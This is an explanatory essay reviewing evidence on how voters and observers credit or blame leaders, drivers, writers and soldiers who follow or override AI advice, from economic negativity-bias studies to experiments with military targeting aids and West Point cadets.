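Judges, caseworkers and managers usually have someone above them who can review their decisions. A president or prime minister answers mainly to voters, who, according to Weaver's theory, punish failure more than they reward success. The size of that imbalance affects how leaders should weigh the credit for a successful override against the blame for a failed one.

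### How much more voters punish failure

The best numbers come from the economy, because voters react to it year after year. Lockwood and Rockey (2020), in *Negative Voters?*, collect earlier estimates from several countries. In Denmark, Nannestad and Paldam found that support for the government was about three times as sensitive to a worsening economy as to an improving one. In the UK, rises in unemployment affected pessimism about the economy much more than falls did. Several studies of US presidents found that they lose votes in bad times but gain few in good times.

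Lockwood and Rockey also studied US governors, comparing the change in each county's unemployment rate over the two years before an election with the vote for the governor's party. The party lost markedly more votes where unemployment rose, but its vote changed little where unemployment fell. Governors have limited control over unemployment, so this is evidence about how voters react to results rather than to decisions. Voters' reaction to a decision may also depend on who recommended it.

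Lockwood and Rockey explore loss aversion as the explanation. In one version of their model, voters compare each party's policy with the one already in force. When voters' views shift, the party in power should therefore change its policy less than its challenger does, and elections to the US House of Representatives from 1980 to 2012 fit this pattern. A leader with such voters would see existing policy as the safe choice, and so would find it easy to follow an AI's recommendation to keep a policy and easy to override a recommendation to change it.

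Experiments can test whether blame outweighs credit for a single politician. *Information Valence and Evaluations of Congress and Individual Legislators*, which Munis and Ashton (2018) describe as a very rough draft, reports six experiments with 2,242 people recruited online. In one, 339 people read about a congressman who had proposed an average of 13 bills in each of his first five terms. Depending on the version they read, he proposed 8, 13 or 18 in his sixth. The drop to 8 lowered people's rating of his whole career by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, while the rise to 18 raised it by 0.11.

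Bad news therefore had about twice the effect of good news, but the evidence for this ratio is weak. Only the drop had a statistically significant effect, and Munis and Ashton don't report a test of whether the two effects differ in size. In a matching experiment about Congress as a whole, neither change had a clear effect.

They found a clearer imbalance in how long people take to change their minds. When a legislator of average ability started to pass more bills than usual, people needed about three two-year terms to accept that he had improved. When he started to pass fewer, they needed almost one term less to conclude that he had got worse. A minister with a reputation for bad overrides might need a long run of good ones to lose it.

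### How party loyalty changes the reaction

Two of the experiments come closest to an election. In the first, people read about up to six acts by a politician who either had a bad record and was now doing well, or had a good record and was now doing badly. They said when they had read enough to vote for or against him. The second was a version of the first that asked about approval of Congress. The averages below are calculated from the published regression estimates.

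| Who people judged | Good acts needed to win support | Bad acts needed to lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator from the other party | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Legislator from their own party | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Congress controlled by the other party | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Congress controlled by their own party | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Only people judging a Congress controlled by the other party were significantly quicker to punish than to reward. People judging a legislator from their own party needed about 1.5 more acts to turn against him than to support him. When the experiment gave Congress a party label, the label was always Republican, so the results for Congress may partly reflect differences between Republicans and Democrats.

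So the three-to-one ratio from Denmark may be a poor guide to how any particular group of voters treats a leader. Voters without strong loyalties plausibly produce most of the swing when the economy changes, which would reconcile the two kinds of evidence. A minister who needs those voters would then have more to fear from a failed override than one who depends on loyal supporters.

Party loyalty also affects what voters do with expert evidence. In *Who Do Voters Blame for Policy Failure?*, Lyons and Jaeger (2014) described an invented budget crisis in a US state and varied which parties held power, whether one party controlled the whole government, and what nonpartisan experts said about the crisis. People ignored expert information that challenged their party's account, but used information that supported it to blame the other party more.

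An AI's recommendation could easily be used the same way. If the minister overrides it and the town floods, the opposition can quote it while the minister's supporters dismiss it. If the minister had followed it, the opposition could complain about government by machine instead. This evidence suggests that the recommendation would affect how people argue after a disaster more than how many people blame the minister. But the budget experiment involved human experts, and voters may not yet connect an AI system with either party.

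### How much credit the AI takes

A leader can also get less credit for following an AI. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested how using AI affects credit and blame, with 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore in 2023. Participants read about Robin, who skims a blog post and then publishes it. The post either gives many people useful information or spreads harmful disinformation. Depending on the version, Robin wrote the post without AI, generated it with a standard chatbot, or generated it with a personalised chatbot trained on Robin's earlier writing. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

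| Country | Standard AI: change in credit | Standard AI: change in blame | Personalised AI: change in credit | Personalised AI: change in blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | −18.5 | +11.4 | −4.2 | +13.2 |
| US | −24.7 | +5.5 | −7.2 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −3.1 | −6.7 | +2.2 |

The changes are relative to writing without AI, a comparison that a programming error spoiled in Singapore. The only statistically significant changes were the three losses of credit with the standard chatbot and the two increases in blame in the UK. Using a standard AI therefore reduced Robin's credit everywhere without clearly reducing the blame.

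Robin lost little or no credit by using the personalised chatbot, presumably because people saw the result as partly Robin's earlier work. A minister might likewise keep more credit for following a system built on the minister's own past decisions than for following one that every ministry uses.

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, studied an AI that only assists. They asked 746 people about a driver whose AI assistant was either active or inactive, and whose car either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated how much they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100.

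| Effect of an active assistant | After a crash | After avoiding a crash |
|---|---|---|
| On the driver's responsibility | −28 | −43 |
| On the assistant's responsibility | +47 | +137 |

People held the driver and the active assistant about equally responsible when the car avoided a crash, but held the driver much more responsible when it crashed. Longin and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that people see advisers as having more control over good outcomes than bad ones, which researchers have also found with human advisers. Yet participants consistently described the AI as a tool.

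A follow-up with 194 people replaced the AI with an ordinary warning system. Longin and colleagues conclude that people no longer divided responsibility between the driver and the system. The evidence supports this conclusion better for the system than for the driver. An active ordinary system still lowered the driver's rating by 17 points after a crash, though the main statistical test couldn't distinguish this drop from chance.

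Both experiments suggest that a leader who follows good AI advice will get less credit than one who reaches the same result alone. But neither shows what happens to someone who overrides the AI, because Robin never rejects the chatbot's draft, and the driving experiment varied whether the assistant was active, not whether the driver obeyed it.

### When lost credit matters more than saved blame

How much this loss of credit matters depends on negativity bias. Leaders lean towards following the AI if the extra blame for a failed override is larger than the extra credit for a successful one, and towards overriding it if the reverse is true.

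The driving results can be applied here if people judge a driver who overrides the assistant as they judge one whose assistant is inactive. Following the assistant then reduces the driver's blame for a crash by 28 points of responsibility and the credit for a success by 43. If the two outcomes count equally, overriding is better for the driver's reputation. If failures count three times as much, as in the Danish estimate, the 28 points become 84, and following is better. Following becomes the better choice once failures count more than about 1.5 times as much as successes.

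The blog results support overriding the AI more strongly. In the UK and the US, using the standard chatbot lowered credit without lowering blame, so following its advice is worse for a leader's reputation however heavily voters weigh failure. In China, using the chatbot lowered blame by about 3 points and credit by about 12, so following its advice is better only if voters weigh failures nearly four times as heavily as successes.

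The assumption behind both calculations favors people who override. A driver who ignores a correct warning and crashes probably gets more blame than one who had no warning, just as jurors were much harsher on a radiologist who missed something the AI had found. But a successful override may also earn more credit than deciding alone, since the leader was visibly right where the AI was wrong. These experiments measured neither reaction, so they can't show whether a real leader would tend to follow or override a recommendation.

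### Accepting blame and passing it on

Leaders can also influence blame after a failure by how they explain it. Miller and Reeves (2021), in *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?*, compared executives who accepted responsibility for a crisis with executives who blamed others. They found, in both simplified and real-world cases, that accepting blame preserved more public support and that people saw executives who did so as better leaders. Executives would still have done better to avoid the crisis.

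If this holds for AI, a minister who says "the system advised it" after the wall fails will lose more support than one who says "I decided, and I was wrong". A minister can give the second answer whether they followed the AI or overrode it, so it doesn't favour either choice. But the AI would be less useful as a scapegoat, so following it would protect a leader only if voters excused the decision without being asked to.

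Blaming a machine may work differently from blaming other people. Voters might find it less cowardly than blaming a junior official, who could lose their job over it, but also more absurd, since the minister could have overruled the machine without risking a resignation. A version of the experiment with an AI as the scapegoat would be fairly easy to run.

Citizens tend to favour action over inaction when a government faces a crisis, which is the opposite of what omission bias would predict. A minister who overrides the AI in version B by leaving the town alone could therefore face extra criticism for doing nothing, even though people often judge harmful omissions leniently in private life.

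### Voters and leaders who reject expert advice

There is little evidence on how voters treat leaders who follow or reject expert advice, which is the closest familiar equivalent to advice from an AI. In an experiment described in The Conversation, voters in a small-stakes gamble often preferred their own private information to the experts' advice. People who do this themselves may forgive a leader who does the same, but they could also hold leaders to a higher standard, particularly when a mistake could kill people.

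Attitudes to experts also differ within a country. The Loop's *Covid-19 has been a double-edged sword for experts* reports that 72% of people across 140 countries trusted scientists, but that a sizeable minority was more sceptical and some groups called for public health experts to be removed. A leader whose voters come mainly from that minority could gain support by rejecting expert advice, at least until the results were known. This fits the drunk driver experiment, in which the people who trusted experts most were the ones who blamed a judge for overriding the algorithm.

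Agreement among experts can make their advice less persuasive. In *When consensus hurts*, De Moragas (2022) models voters who can't see whether experts have a personal interest in a policy. If the experts all support it, they may share good information, or they may share an interest and be ignoring their information. When their interests are closely enough related, the policy can lose votes as more experts endorse it.

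In a hypothetical example, five experts assess a policy that is equally likely to be good or bad. There is a 20% chance that all five have an interest in the policy and will endorse it whatever the facts. Otherwise, each judges it independently and is right 80% of the time. If four of the five endorse the policy, voters can rule out a shared interest, and the policy has about a 98% chance of being good. If all five endorse it, the chance is only about 70%.

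Voters might suspect the same of AI systems. If five systems from one company all recommend evacuation, they may have found the same danger or may share a flaw. A minister who overrode them would have a better excuse than one who sided with one of five independent engineers against the other four. However, De Moragas's paper is preliminary and purely theoretical, and it concerns votes for a policy, not blame after the policy fails.

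### How leaders differ from other officials

Secrecy is one reason to be careful about applying results on judges to presidents. In the experiments on judges and doctors, participants always learned what the AI had recommended. Advice to a head of government may stay confidential for decades, so voters may never know that a leader overrode it.

Partial secrecy can push a leader towards following an AI's recommendation. Suppose a failed override brings 2 points of extra blame if the public learns of the recommendation, and a successful one brings 2 points of extra credit. These cancel out if the public always learns of it, but a disaster is more likely than a success to bring an inquiry that reveals it. If the public learns of the recommendation after 80% of failures and 20% of successes, a failed override brings an average of 1.6 points of extra blame, and a successful one brings an average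 of 0.4 points of extra credit. A leader who is free to publish the advice after a success can restore the balance, but one who received it as military intelligence probably can't.

Political leaders also rarely have a single adviser; as Migrow, Park and Squintani point out, they rely on experts, consultants and political associates. If the AI recommends evacuation and the chief engineer recommends staying, the minister has to override one of them and can cite the other afterwards. Most of the experiments on blame put one person against one machine, so we can learn little from them about a leader who overrides the AI on the advice of a respected general, or who follows it when every human adviser disagrees.

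Political leaders also make fewer decisions on which to judge them. A bail judge handles hundreds of cases, so an observer could compare the judge's overrides with the algorithm's record. A prime minister may order only one or two major evacuations in a career. An observer would need to see nearly 200 overrides to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a leader who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time. Voters will form an opinion long before that, so luck in one dramatic case can decide whether a leader looks wise or reckless.

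This affects Levy's argument about reputation in two ways. An evaluator who sees only one decision has little evidence beyond whether the leader contradicted the advice and what happened next, so an impressive override may greatly affect their opinion of the leader. But a first-term president facing their first war has little evidence of their own ability, unlike the judges in Levy's model.

Finally, people often disagree about whether a leader's decision succeeded. Everyone can see whether the sea wall held, but it is much harder to tell whether a military strike prevented an attack or whether a lockdown did more good than harm. Each party can then claim that the results prove it right. If supporters call every outcome a success and opponents call every outcome a failure, the leader's reputation barely depends on being right, and the override threshold loses most of its meaning. The only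 remaining factor is how each group feels about using AI at all.

Leaders may also lack the safe option that judges have. The bail judges who detained more high-risk defendants before an election were choosing the option whose mistakes the public doesn't see. A minister deciding whether to evacuate a town before the storm has no such option, because the public would notice either a needless evacuation or a flooded town.

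### Soldiers and targeting aids

Military decisions combine several of these features, and armed forces already use AI advice to make them. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources to help identify targets. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). Before that war, 20 people in a US Army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in Iraq.

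Critics worry that soldiers will approve whatever such a system recommends. *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested this. They built a close replica of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog.

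*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI. The gap was largest when the strike would do a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

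These participants relied on the AI least when a strike might kill many civilians. This fits poorly with the idea that people follow an AI to protect themselves from blame, since an officer should worry about blame most in those cases and so have the most reason to follow the recommendation. The participants may have expected others to judge them more harshly for killing civilians on a machine's advice, or they may have doubted the machine. The published summaries don't report a measure of expected blame that could distinguish these explanations.

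Following the AI in this experiment also meant approving a lethal act. The experiment therefore resembles version B of the storm, where the AI recommends acting rather than doing nothing. Soldiers might be much less willing to override an AI that advised them to hold fire, because if the override went wrong, they would be responsible for deaths they could have avoided by doing nothing, as the AI advised.

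Real operations may not match the experiment. Early press reports suggested that Israeli soldiers in Gaza had only seconds to check each target from a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence in a target that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders made the most important decision before any soldier saw a recommendation. A leader who sets that level chooses how much risk to accept across thousands of cases, and overriding one recommendation does little to change the overall risk.

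### Cadets who could change their answer

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 future US officers at the West Point military academy. The cadets had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

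In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that both groups were much more likely to distrust good advice than to accept bad advice.

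That conclusion is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues say the test covered only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But if 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them, there would be about 519 trials with advice of any kind, and the cadets' percentages are based on 516. The count therefore seems to include cadets who answered correctly, learned that the AI agreed, and kept their answer. If about half of the advice was correct, 44.4% of all these trials would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe.

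The figures for switching to a wrong answer don't have this problem. They suggest that the cadets were less easily misled, although the two groups took the test three years apart and differed in more than military training. Cadets switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested than when testing was still under way (8.5% against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference, so the cadets seem to have been responding to evidence more than fearing to defy a machine.

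The cadets would not be blamed for a wrong answer, and they committed to an answer before seeing the advice, so their own judgment was a natural reference point. A president who reads the AI's recommendation in the opening line of a briefing may find it harder to treat their own view as the default.

Military staff sometimes override a machine's correct output, with terrible results. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

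### AI advice on war and strategy

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studies decisions closer to those that top leaders make. In October 2023 he surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad. He used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a system at random to estimate the effect of each.

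The officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the chance of success, which counts against the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. But trusting a system is different from obeying it, and a president may want different things from it than an officer does.

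Lushenko expects that if a war based on AI advice fails, the leaders who adopted the advice will face consequences ranging from censure to removal from office. He bases this on earlier research into how the public treats leaders after wars, not on the survey. His prediction supports the view that following an AI gives leaders little protection, but it doesn't address whether they would fare better by overriding it. A president who rejected the AI's advice and lost the war could presumably lose office too.

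US political and military officials have experimented with AI in strategic discussions, according to Lushenko, but most of the military evidence concerns people who identify or approve targets. An Australian Army Research Centre article on battlefield simulations warns against assuming that people will always consider an AI tool's output. Even if leaders are equally sceptical, the reason may be pride, experience or distrust of the technology rather than a calculation about blame.

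AI may affect commanders most by making restraint an explicit decision. The laws of war allow armed forces to attack lawful targets but don't require it, and Shereshevsky argues that limited capacity has been one reason for restraint. In his example, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. In the past, a commander could leave most potential targets alone because nobody had found them. When an AI lists new targets every day, leaving one alone means rejecting a recommendation. If an attack later comes from that target, investigators will know exactly which recommendation the commander rejected.
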